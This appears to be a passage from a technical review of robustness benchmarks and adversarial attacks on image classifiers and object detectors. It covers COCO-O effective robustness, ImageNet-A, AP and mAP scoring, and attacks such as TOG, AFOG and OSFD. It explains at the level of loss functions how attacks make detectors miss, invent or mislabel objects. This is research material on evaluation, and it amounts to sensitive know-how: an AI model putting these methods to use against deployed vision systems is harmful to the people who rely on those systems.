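For example, DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 9.0 on sketches, 30.0 on weather, 12.3 on cartoons, 23.9 on paintings, 11.6 on tattoos and 15.7 on handicrafts, an average of 17.08. Its COCO AP was 42.0, so the line predicts an average of 0.45 × 42.0 = 18.90. DETR's effective robustness is the difference, 17.08 − 18.90 = −1.82.

The same calculation for the Faster R-CNN above gives −0.41. So DETR has the higher COCO-O score but the lower effective robustness, because the COCO-O score expected from its COCO score was higher. Giving Faster R-CNN a transformer backbone, PVTv2-B2, raised its effective robustness to +4.33. Changes to other parts of the detector had little effect on effective robustness or lowered it.

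A detector that scores zero on this scale does about as well as the older ones, which lost more than half their AP, so zero is still a weak result in absolute terms. Even the PVTv2-B2 version fell from 45.6 AP on COCO to 24.9 on COCO-O. The scale also depends on the 11 detectors used to fit the line, so effective robustness figures from papers that fitted different lines are not comparable.

### ImageNet-A and the word "adversarial"

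In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. They downloaded candidates for 200 ImageNet classes from sites including iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 images of each specific mistake, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx. Finally, graduate students selected clear photographs that fit only one class.

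Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after filtering with the ResNet-50s, and 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated mistakes. The students chose 80 of those.

ImageNet-A, like a PGD attack, comes from a search for a model's errors, but the search ran over existing, unaltered photographs. There is no perturbation limit ε, and a photograph may differ from typical ImageNet images in background, pose or lighting. The failures are also often easier to explain than those PGD produces. The researchers found that classifiers associated shovels with snow and hummingbirds with feeders, so an unusual background could mislead them.

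The search also targeted only those two ResNet-50s, which fail on the set by construction. For every other model, ImageNet-A tests whether those failures transfer. At first they transferred very well. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right, and DenseNet-121, a different architecture, got about 2%. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The vision transformer DeiT-base reached 28.2%. These models all date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

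This kind of selection affects comparisons between models. If a ResNet-50 recognises a photograph and another model doesn't, the photograph is left out of the set. ImageNet-A therefore covers many of the ResNet-50s' weaknesses, but it covers another model's weaknesses only where they overlap with those of the ResNet-50s. A model could do better on ImageNet-A because it has fewer weaknesses than a ResNet-50, or partly because its weaknesses are different.

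### Does robustness to attacks carry over?

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) compares attack and corruption robustness across 61 object detectors. Its attack score is a detector's lowest mAP under two iterative white-box attacks. Its corruption score is the lowest mAP across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and some newer ones, all at severity 3. The researchers found no correlation between the two scores on COCO, but clean performance correlated strongly with corruption robustness.

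This is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Detectors failed almost completely on a few of the newer corruptions, such as some types of motion blur and fog, and one such failure determines the whole corruption score. The researchers write that scores this low hardly allow conclusions, but they also report that their findings held when they used averages.

A similar problem arose with 76 segmentation models. Almost all of them failed under ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255, which left too little variation to measure a correlation with how well they handled corruptions. Models that resisted ℓ2 attacks better also tended to handle corruptions better, but the relationship was not strong.

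Comparing a model with an adversarially trained counterpart is a more useful way to measure the effect of a defence than correlations across dozens of architectures, which can't isolate that effect. The table gives two such comparisons, with ImageNet-R error rates converted to accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes (ResNet-50) | 92.1% | 74.9% |
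| ImageNet-R (ResNet-50) | 36.1% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-A (ResNet-50) | 2.17% | 1.68% |
| COCO (SSD and RobustDet) | 42.0 mAP | 31.0 mAP |
| COCO-O (SSD and RobustDet) | 18.7 mAP | 13.7 mAP |

Adversarial training lowered every score. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R had been trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, the same budget RobustBench uses. Its gap between photographs and renditions shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points because the model became much worse at recognising ordinary photographs, so reporting only the gap would make this look like progress. The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A studies took their adversarially trained models from the same earlier paper on fast adversarial training, so their results are not really independent.

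The adversarially trained detector RobustDet kept about 44% of its clean score on COCO-O, as did the undefended SSD. Its effective robustness was −0.28, against −0.18 for SSD. Mao and colleagues conclude from RobustDet's COCO-O score that it generalises poorly, but its low score seems to come mostly from being a weaker detector in general. There is little sign that the defence made it more or less sensitive to the shift.

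Training a detector on both clean and adversarial images can help when the two groups are normalised separately. Det-AdvProp does this, mainly to improve performance on clean images. It raised the EfficientDet-D1 detector's mAP from 40.2 to 40.8 on COCO and from 22.0 to 22.9 on COCO-O.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found a larger benefit from adversarial logit pairing, a defence that determined attackers had already broken. They tested it on sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image gradually changes, for example by brightening or tilting, and counted how often the model's answer flipped from one frame to the next. On Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images, the defence reduced the flip rate by 41%.

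The classifier comparisons date from 2019 to 2021, before the models that now lead RobustBench, and stronger defences might do better. On the existing evidence, a score on ImageNet-C or COCO-O is a poor substitute for testing a model with an attack, and adversarial training does not reliably improve those scores.

### The case for fixed sets, and the case against

Fixed test sets take less compute to run than an AutoAttack evaluation. A classifier labels each of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images once. In AutoAttack, Square Attack alone uses its full 5,000 queries on every image that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. RobustBench's top ImageNet model has 2,984 such images, which comes to about 15 million queries. Even ImageNet-C, with 3.75 million images, requires fewer.

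An evaluator also needs only the model's predictions, so masked gradients can't inflate the score. The evaluator can test defences that RobustBench excludes because they use randomness or run an optimization loop during inference. Two research groups that test the same model on ImageNet-A should get nearly the same score without agreeing on attack settings such as step size or the number of random restarts.

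The other main argument for corrupted test sets is realism, since fog and blur affect cameras far more often than attacks do. Some researchers doubted that results on simulated corruptions predict results on real ones, so Hendrycks and colleagues tested this for blur with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. Michaelis and colleagues report that gains on their simulated corruptions were accompanied by better detection in real rain, snow and fog.

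Mao and colleagues prefer collected images to simulated ones, because simulation has difficulty changing an object's shape or pose and can leave artefacts. But a collected set covers only the shifts that its makers thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of North American shopfronts. Its error rate was 27.2% on similar images and 56.7% on French shopfronts. They also tried several data augmentation methods, which train a model on artificially varied images. The best one reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%, though some of the methods had helped a good deal on ImageNet-R.

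*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that a robustness estimate depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes, and that some corruptions overlap, meaning that models which handle one well also handle the other well. ImageNet-C probably contains such overlaps. For all seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main comparison, the corruption errors for Gaussian noise and shot noise are within two points of each other, so including both comes close to counting the same weakness twice.

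Fixed sets can also become easier as training data grows. Pre-training a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram images cut its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram has many drawings and other artwork, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was still outside that model's training distribution. Mao and colleagues give the same warning about the large pre-trained detectors that led their COCO-O ranking in 2023. An attack computed afresh for each model is less affected, because the evaluator generates the images after the model has been trained.

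## Scoring object detection under attack

Papers on attacks against detectors mostly base their scores on average precision (AP), which is also used to report results on COCO-C and COCO-O. AP is harder to interpret than a classifier's accuracy because a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1, and an attack can corrupt only some of them.

### Average precision step by step

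A predicted box rarely lines up exactly with the true one, so scoring needs a rule for deciding whether it is close enough. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

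Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, set out the rest of the calculation before introducing their own toolkit for diagnosing detection errors. For one class and one IoU threshold, such as 0.5, it goes as follows:

1. Match predictions to true boxes of the same class in the same image. A match requires an IoU at or above the threshold, and each true box can have only one match.
2. Count each matched prediction as a true positive and every other prediction as a false positive. If a detector draws two boxes around one dog, one of them is a false positive.
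3. Pool the predictions from all images and rank them by confidence, highest first.
4. Go down the ranking and calculate two fractions after each prediction. Precision is the share of predictions so far that are true positives. Recall is the share of the class's true objects found so far.
5. Plot precision against recall, then raise each precision value to the highest one found at the same or greater recall. This interpolation removes temporary dips from the curve.
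6. Take the area under the curve. This is the average precision (AP) for the class. It runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values over all classes. Confidence affects mAP only through the ranking of detections, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

AP50 is the result at an IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO AP repeats the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. The box 20 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.67, so it is a true positive at the first four thresholds and a false positive at the other six. It therefore gets full credit in AP50 but only partial credit in COCO AP.

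Papers use "mAP" for both AP50 and AP averaged over IoU thresholds. Winter and colleagues calculate mAP at a threshold of 0.5, so theirs is an AP50. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines mAP as an average over IoU thresholds, but its clean mAP of 58.1% for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on COCO is probably also an AP50. Mao and colleagues report a COCO AP of 37.4 for a detector of the same description, and the gap is far too large to be explained by a difference in training.

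Implementations also differ in how they match predicted boxes to objects. COCO's own scoring code, written by Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin in 2015, goes through the predictions in order of confidence, so if two boxes qualify for the same object, the more confident one gets the match. In Bolya and colleagues' description, the box with the larger overlap gets it. Suppose a test set contains one dog and two predicted boxes for it, one with confidence 0.9 and IoU 0.6, the other with confidence 0.7 and IoU 0.9. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, COCO's code gives an AP of 1 because the top-ranked box is a true positive. Under the largest-overlap rule, that box is a false positive and AP is 0.5.

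### How detectors fail under attack

Many detectors have a loss with three parts: objectness (whether a box contains any object), class and box position. An attacker can choose which part to target to make the detector miss objects, mislabel them, report objects that aren't there or shift the boxes.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes TOG, a family of attacks that exploits this division. The vanishing attack uses the gradient of the objectness loss to suppress real objects, and the fabrication attack uses it to create false ones. The mislabelling attack gives every detected object a new target class and leaves the other two parts of the loss unchanged. A companion paper, *TOG* (2020), shows the results on a photograph of a person riding a bicycle. After the vanishing attack, the detector SSD300 found neither the person nor the bicycle. After the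 fabrication attack, it reported many imprecise boxes, all with high confidence. After the mislabelling attack, it drew the same boxes as on the original image but gave them the wrong labels.

Attacks that misplace boxes can exploit non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step. Many detectors produce several overlapping candidate boxes for each object, then keep the most confident and discard the others. ShiftAttack, as Winter and colleagues describe it, raises the confidence of badly placed candidates so that they replace the good ones. Some fabrication attacks exploit the same step. Daedalus shrinks the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, so the detector keeps them and outputs many false positives. PhantomSponges adds so many false objects that it also slows the detector down, which accuracy scores don't measure.

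Other attacks aim to make the detector's output wrong without targeting a particular kind of error. The detector then misses some objects, misclassifies others and reports some that aren't there.

### Scores for particular failures

Each of these failures can lower mAP, so a drop in mAP does not show which ones occurred. Winter and colleagues add two scores, inspired by error-analysis tools such as TIDE, that help distinguish them.

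**APloc** is average precision with all classes merged into one. A box around a dog counts as a true positive even if the detector calls the dog a cat. APloc therefore falls when the detector misses objects or invents them, but mislabeling them has little effect on it. COCO's scoring code has a setting that ignores class labels.

**CSR**, the classification success ratio, is the share of true objects that the detector finds and labels correctly:

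CSR = true objects found with the right class / all true objects

An object that the detector misses under attack stays in CSR's denominator, so it lowers the score exactly as much as a mislabelled object. CSR is therefore not quite the measure of classification independent of localisation failures that Winter and colleagues present it as. It is more informative alongside APloc. In their tests on YOLOv3, one mislabelling attack cut CSR by 51.0% but APloc by only 19.5%.

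How to count a correct label is also ambiguous. Winter and colleagues write that they check the class of the most confident box that overlaps the object enough, but also that CSR is equivalent to recall over all classes. Suppose an attack adds a "cat" box at confidence 0.9 on top of a dog that the detector still labels correctly at 0.8. The dog counts as found for recall because a correct box exists, but it fails the check because the most confident box is labeled "cat".

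CSR has no penalty for boxes on empty background. For those, Winter and colleagues describe a false-positive rate, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of predictions. That is the same as one minus precision. Nguyen and colleagues use the same name for a different fraction:

false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

A true negative would be an object that is neither in the image nor in the detector's output. There is no natural way to count such objects in a photograph, so a score that uses them depends on how the paper counts them. The false-negative rate is easier to define, as the share of true objects that the detector missed.

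### Two dogs and two cats

Suppose a test set contains only two dogs and two cats. Before any attack, the detector finds all four with well-placed boxes, correct labels and a confidence of 0.8. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, mAP, APloc and CSR are all 1.

**The detector calls both dogs cats, at confidence 0.9.** It now makes no dog predictions, so the AP for dogs is 0. The ranking for cats has four entries:

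| Rank | Confidence | Object in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Dog | 0/1 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Dog | 0/2 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Cat | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 |

Precision is highest, at 0.5, where recall is greatest. Interpolation therefore raises the whole curve to 0.5, and the area under it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The mean over the two classes is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. With the labels merged, all four boxes still match an animal, so APloc is 1. The detector labels two of the four animals correctly, so CSR is 2/4 = 0.5.

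**Both dogs vanish.** The AP for dogs is 0 and the AP for cats stays at 1, so mAP is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In the merged ranking, precision is 1 until the curve ends at a recall of 2/4, so APloc, the area under the curve, is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. CSR is again 2/4 = 0.5. COCO's code would report APloc as about 0.505 because it averages precision at 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, and 51 of those are at or below 0.5.

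Suppose the detector outputs four false cat boxes on empty background, each with confidence 0.9. AP for dogs stays at 1. For cats, the four false boxes rank above the two correct ones, so precision is 1/5 after the first correct box and 2/6 after the second. With interpolation, AP for cats is 1/3, and mAP is (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.67. In the merged ranking, the correct boxes for all four animals come after the four false boxes, so precision rises from 1/5 to 2/6, 3/7 and then 4/8, and APloc is 0.5. CSR is 1 because all four animals still have correct boxes.

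When the detector reports the same four nonexistent cats at confidence 0.5, their boxes now rank below those of every real animal. Recall has already reached 1 at a precision of 1 before the first false box appears, so the false boxes don't reduce the area under the precision-recall curve, and all three scores stay at 1.

The table adds Winter and colleagues' false-positive rate and a case of misplacement, in which both dog boxes are 100 pixels square, shift 40 pixels sideways and fall to 0.7 confidence. Their IoU with the true boxes is then 6,000/14,000, or 0.43.

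| Effect of the attack | mAP | APloc | CSR | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs called cats at 0.9 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Dogs vanish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Dog boxes slide 40 pixels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Four false cats at 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Four false cats at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

Mislabelling dogs as cats lowers mAP more than making the dogs vanish, because the mislabelled dogs are missing from the dog ranking and also push real cats down in the cat ranking. But mislabelling isn't necessarily the worse failure in practice, since, as Bolya and colleagues point out, the importance of an error depends on the application. A doctor can correct a slightly misplaced box around a tumour, but a robot needs an accurate location to grasp an object.

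In this example, mAP, APloc and CSR are the same whether the dogs vanish or are misplaced, and only the false-positive rate differs. If the dog boxes moved by only 20 pixels, none of these metrics would change, because an IoU of 0.67 still counts as a match at the 0.5 threshold. COCO AP would change. The dogs would score 1 at four of its ten thresholds and 0 at the other six, for an average of 0.4, so COCO AP would be (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7.

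### False alarms that mAP misses

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because mAP is perfect even though half of the detector's output is false. Someone who deploys a detector has to pick a confidence threshold and ignore every box below it. A threshold of 0.6 would remove the four false cats, but at 0.4 the user would see them among eight detected animals. mAP is calculated from the entire ranking without applying a working threshold, so it can't distinguish these cases.

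mAP can also miss vanishing objects, because it uses confidence scores only to rank detections. If an attack lowers a detector's confidence in both dogs in an image from 0.8 to 0.4 but leaves their boxes and labels correct, the ranking for dogs still contains no false positives and mAP stays at 1. However, a system that discards detections below 0.5 would no longer detect either dog.

Two rules in COCO's scoring code can also affect the score after a fabrication attack. First, the code leaves any class with no true objects out of the mean. If the four invented animals were birds instead of cats, mAP would be 1 even at confidence 0.9, while APloc would still fall to 0.5. This could matter for papers that test on only a few hundred images, which can easily lack a rare class. Second, the code keeps only the 100 most confident boxes per class in each image. If an attack invented 100 cats at 0.9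 in one photograph, the code would discard the boxes for real cats at 0.8 and count those cats as missed.

TIDE (Bolya et al.) gives a more detailed diagnosis by sorting errors into six types: wrong class, wrong location, both at once, duplicate box, background mistaken for an object, and missed object. A box counts as background if its IoU with every true box is at most 0.1, and as a location error if it has the right class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. TIDE weighs each type by correcting all errors of that type and measuring how much mAP rises. When the dogs become cats, correcting the labels raises mAP from 0.25 to 1, so the weight of class errors is 0.75. Deleting the four false cats at 0.9 raises mAP by 0.33. Deleting the false cats at 0.5 doesn't raise it, because the weights come from mAP and so have the same weakness.

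TIDE corrects each error type separately, starting from the original predictions. COCO's own analysis tool corrects one type after another and keeps the earlier corrections, which exaggerates the importance of types corrected later. When Bolya and colleagues analyzed predictions from the detector Mask R-CNN, background errors looked far less important if they were corrected before class errors instead of after them.

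HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a robustness-testing toolkit, recommends reporting separate measures for invented, vanished and misclassified objects alongside mAP. To catch false alarms like the cats at 0.5, the evaluator also has to calculate precision or the false-positive rate at the confidence threshold the deployed system would use.

### What counts as a successful attack

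Many papers report an attack success rate, but each defines success for its own goal, and the definitions differ in almost every respect. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) presents EBAD, an attack meant to make a detector mistake one object for another. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents ASC, which alters pixels around an object's outline so that the detector misses it.

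| | EBAD | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the detector report a chosen wrong class | Make the object undetected |
| COCO test set | 500 images with 2 to 6 objects each | 1,000 people and 1,000 other objects |
| Score | Successful attacks / all attacks | Objects still detected / all target objects |
| Required IoU | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 |
| Required confidence | None in the definition | Above 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the detector |
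| Stronger attack | Higher score | Lower score |

EBAD's low IoU threshold and ASC's higher one both favour the attacker. EBAD succeeds when a box with the target label matches the object, which is easier with a low threshold. ASC succeeds when no box matches the object, which is easier with a high threshold. ASC's rule therefore counts a person as missed even if the detector still finds them but draws the box badly.

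Suppose an attack leaves Faster R-CNN with only one box near a dog, labelled "cat", with an IoU of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.6. If "cat" was the attack's target label, Cai and colleagues would count this as a successful mislabelling. Zhang and colleagues would count the dog as vanished, since the IoU is below 0.5. TIDE would classify the box as an error of both class and location.

EBAD's rule also doesn't require the original label to disappear. An attack meant to turn a dog into a cat succeeds even if the detector reports both in the same place. Cai and colleagues guard against one kind of accidental success by choosing a target class that the detector didn't report in the original image. Otherwise, a real cat near the dog could count as the result of the attack.

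ASC's confidence threshold is 0.3 for Deformable DETR and DAB-DETR and 0.5 for the other seven detectors. A correct box with confidence 0.4 therefore counts as a detection for DAB-DETR but as a disappearance for the original DETR. Zhang and colleagues found Deformable DETR and DAB-DETR easier to attack than the original DETR. The lower threshold can't explain that result, because it should make the two detectors look harder to attack.

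As with classifiers, the rate also depends on whether it counts mistakes made before the attack. Cai and colleagues pick each target from the detector's own output, so the detector has always found the object beforehand. Zhang and colleagues pick labelled objects from the dataset, and YOLOv3 detected only 92.1% of the people in their test before any attack. HEART uses "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on only those the model got right before the attack.

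Other papers define a successful attack differently. DPAttack, which hides objects, succeeds only if it suppresses every box in the image, so hiding nine objects out of ten scores zero. ShiftAttack's success rate counts objects that have lost their correct box but still have a false positive of the same class nearby. Because the definitions are incompatible, Nguyen and colleagues compared attacks by drops in mAP instead of success rates. They cautioned that some attacks aren't designed to lower mAP and may look weak on that measure.

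## Full-image attacks on COCO detectors and what they show

A full-image attack can change every pixel of a photograph slightly, whereas a patch attack makes a visible change in one area. Full-image attacks nearly always succeed if the attacker has the weights of an undefended detector. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) reports that an attack at ε = 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, cut the AP50 of an ordinary Faster R-CNN on COCO from 62.2 to 0.1. Results vary much more when the attacker lacks the weights or the detector has a defence.

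### How an attack uses a detector's losses

A detector such as YOLOv3 examines many candidate boxes. For each one it outputs an objectness score o between 0 and 1, a score for every class, and the box's coordinates. Training lowers the sum of three losses:

L = L_cls + L_box + L_obj

L_cls is high when the correct class gets a low probability, and L_box grows with the distance between the predicted and true coordinates. L_obj compares o with a label t, which is 1 if the candidate contains an object and 0 if it doesn't. For one candidate,

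L_obj = −[ t · ln(o) + (1 − t) · ln(1 − o) ]

An attacker can choose the labels used in the loss as well as the loss itself. Suppose the candidate around a dog has o = 0.9. To hide the dog, the attacker sets t = 0, which gives a loss of −ln(0.1), or 2.30, and runs PGD to lower it. When the loss reaches 0.11, o is 0.1 and most systems would discard the box. To invent an object, the attacker uses the same formula but takes a candidate on empty background, with o = 0.05 for example, and sets t = 1. The loss is then 3.00, and lowering it raises o.

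A mislabelling attack does the same with L_cls and a wrong class. An untargeted attack keeps the correct labels and increases the sum of all the loss terms.

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, while a vanishing attack lowers it for a false one, and the two act most strongly on different boxes. The slope of L_obj with respect to the raw score behind o is o − t. With t = 1, its size is 0.1 when o is 0.9 and 0.9 when o is 0.1, so an untargeted attack pushes hardest on boxes it has already suppressed. With t = 0, the slope is o, so a vanishing attack concentrates on boxes that are still confident.

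Attacking a detector's classification loss, L_cls, can hide objects as well as mislabel them, because many detectors treat background as one more class. If the attack makes the detector classify a dog as background, the dog goes undetected. When Li and colleagues attacked only this loss on three adversarially trained COCO detectors, the main errors were missed objects and background mistaken for objects.

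The loss that an attack targets also affects how robust a detector appears. One adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored an AP50 of 25.5 on COCO when the attack raised the classification loss and 40.5 when it raised the box loss. An evaluation with only the box attack would have overstated its robustness by 15 points.

### From DAG to AFOG

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), from 2017, was one of the first gradient-based attacks on object detectors. It alters the image to lower candidate regions' scores for their correct class and raise their scores for a wrong one. DAG can directly attack only two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them. TOG, from 2020, uses the detector's training losses, so it also works on one-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLOv3, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass.

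On PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 3.6, but it had to attack SSD by transfer and only reduced SSD's mAP from 76.1 to 64.0. TOG reduced SSD's mAP to 0.9. It was also faster than DAG on Faster R-CNN, taking 1.7 seconds per image instead of 8.0.

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), compiled those figures from earlier papers and introduced AFOG, an attack designed for detection transformers. These detectors use attention layers to relate distant parts of an image. AFOG adds a learned map to PGD:

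x_adv = Π( x + A ⊙ P )

P is the perturbation, which starts at random values inside the budget. A is a map of weights that all start at 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two element by element. At each step, AFOG computes the gradient of the class and box losses. It updates P with the gradient's sign, as PGD does, and updates A with the gradient's normalised size, which lets the perturbation grow where it has the most effect. The projection Π then brings the image back within the budget. AFOG doesn't need human labels because it can treat the detector's output on the clean image as correct.

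Two variants change the labels. AFOG-V (vanishing) lowers the loss against an empty list of objects. AFOG-F (fabrication) treats even low-confidence candidates as real objects and sets each one's target likelihood to 1.

Yahn and colleagues tested twelve detection transformers on COCO at ε = 0.031, about 8/255, with ten steps. The table shows six of them. DINO is a successor to DETR, and Swin-L is its transformer backbone.

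| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

These scores are probably COCO AP, since DETR's clean score is almost identical to the 42.0 that Mao and colleagues reported. The paper calls the test set COCO's test-dev split but gives its size as 5,000 images, the size of val2017.

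The paper's headline figure, a 37.8-fold reduction in mAP, comes from AFOG-F on AlignDETR. The general attack reduced mAP by a factor of 2.5 (DETA) to 14.4 (ViTDet). DETA and AlignDETR look the most robust under the general attack, but both fall below 5 mAP under either of the other losses. Each of the twelve detectors scores 5.1 mAP or lower under whichever of the three attacks lowers its score most. AutoAttack counts the worst case over several attacks because a model that withstands one attack may fail under another.

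The attention map contributes only part of AFOG's strength. Yahn and colleagues report that it improved the attack by 15.1% on average, with the largest improvement, 30.6%, on a detector called InternImage. If that is a relative reduction in mAP, plain PGD would have lowered InternImage's score from 56.9 to about 10.5, compared with 7.3 for AFOG.

AFOG's advantage over earlier attacks is also smaller than it looks. Yahn and colleagues report an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack on a Swin detector, with AFOG reducing the detector to 7.3 mAP and the other attack to 42.3. But AFOG used the target's weights while the other attack used a surrogate model, so much of the gap probably comes from access. TOG also uses the target's weights, and its results are close to AFOG's. AFOG left SSD with 0.5 mAP and TOG left it with 0.9, but TOG was stronger on YOLOv3. Resizing the attacked image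 also removes most of AFOG's effect.

### Does a more accurate detector resist attacks better?

DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, attacks its 61 detectors with PGD and BIM, a similar iterative attack. Both attacks run for up to 20 steps under an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 8/255.

The researchers first describe a weak positive correlation between clean and attacked mAP on COCO, but later conclude that there is none. Either way, clean mAP is a poor guide to robustness. A few detectors, including DINO, DDQ-DETR, GLIP and RTMDet, did well on both clean and attacked images, but only with large backbones such as Swin-L or ResNeXt-101. However, the number of parameters correlated only moderately with robustness. Detectors with transformer backbones did marginally better under attack than those with convolutional ones.

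DetecBench uses generic attacks because the same method has to work on every architecture. It argues that this is enough for comparing detectors, but acknowledges that generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection. The AFOG results suggest that missing these weaknesses could change the detectors' ranking as well as their absolute scores. DETA keeps six times as much mAP as the ResNet-50 version of DETR under the general attack, but slightly less than DETR under the vanishing attack. DetecBench is therefore better evidence that higher clean mAP doesn't bring robustness than it is for how particular detectors rank.

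### Attacks made on one detector and tried on another

Winter and colleagues compared several transfer attacks, which start from one or more surrogates, detectors whose weights the attacker does have:

- **CAA** makes a detector mislabel objects. It uses several surrogates at once and takes account of context, such as which objects tend to appear together.
- **EBAD**, Cai and colleagues' mislabelling attack, also uses several surrogates. It adjusts how much each one contributes by repeatedly querying a victim model for its loss.
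- **OSFD** works on a detector's internal features instead of aiming for a particular wrong output. It suppresses the features that matter most for an object and amplifies those around it, which can make the detector miss, mislabel or invent objects.

Seven detectors trained on COCO were tested on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, whose 20 classes are all in COCO. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, that each detector lost under attack. CAA and EBAD used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and the EBAD column is for the version that queried YOLOv3.

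| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% |
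| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

The paper also reports drops in APloc and CSR, its separate scores for localisation and classification, but the table of these drops has identical rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN. At least one row must be wrong, since the two detectors' mAP results differ widely.

OSFD transfers far better than the other two attacks. When made on YOLOv3, it leaves Faster R-CNN with an mAP of about 7, but DINO still has about 65. OSFD took 44 seconds per image on the researchers' GPU, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA. The attacks don't all use the same perturbation budget. CAA and EBAD both set ε to 30, but ε limits each step in CAA and the total change in EBAD.

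Of the seven detectors Winter and colleagues tested, only DINO, which combines a transformer detector with a large transformer backbone, resisted OSFD. It was also the most accurate on clean images. DETR, another transformer-based detector, lost 89.5% of its mAP to OSFD attacks made on YOLOv3, and Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone lost 85.5%. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors. Convolutional detectors can also resist the mislabelling attacks, since YOLOX lost even less to them than Mask R-CNN did.

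Similarity between backbones may explain more of the pattern. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that adversarial examples transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone. FCOS and DETR share a ResNet-50 backbone with Faster R-CNN, one of the surrogates, and lost much more to CAA and EBAD than Mask R-CNN did. DINO's worst result came from OSFD made on Mask R-CNN, the only source model with a Swin backbone. Winter and colleagues give DINO's largest loss as 27.3% in their text, but their table lists 40.2% for this version of OSFD.

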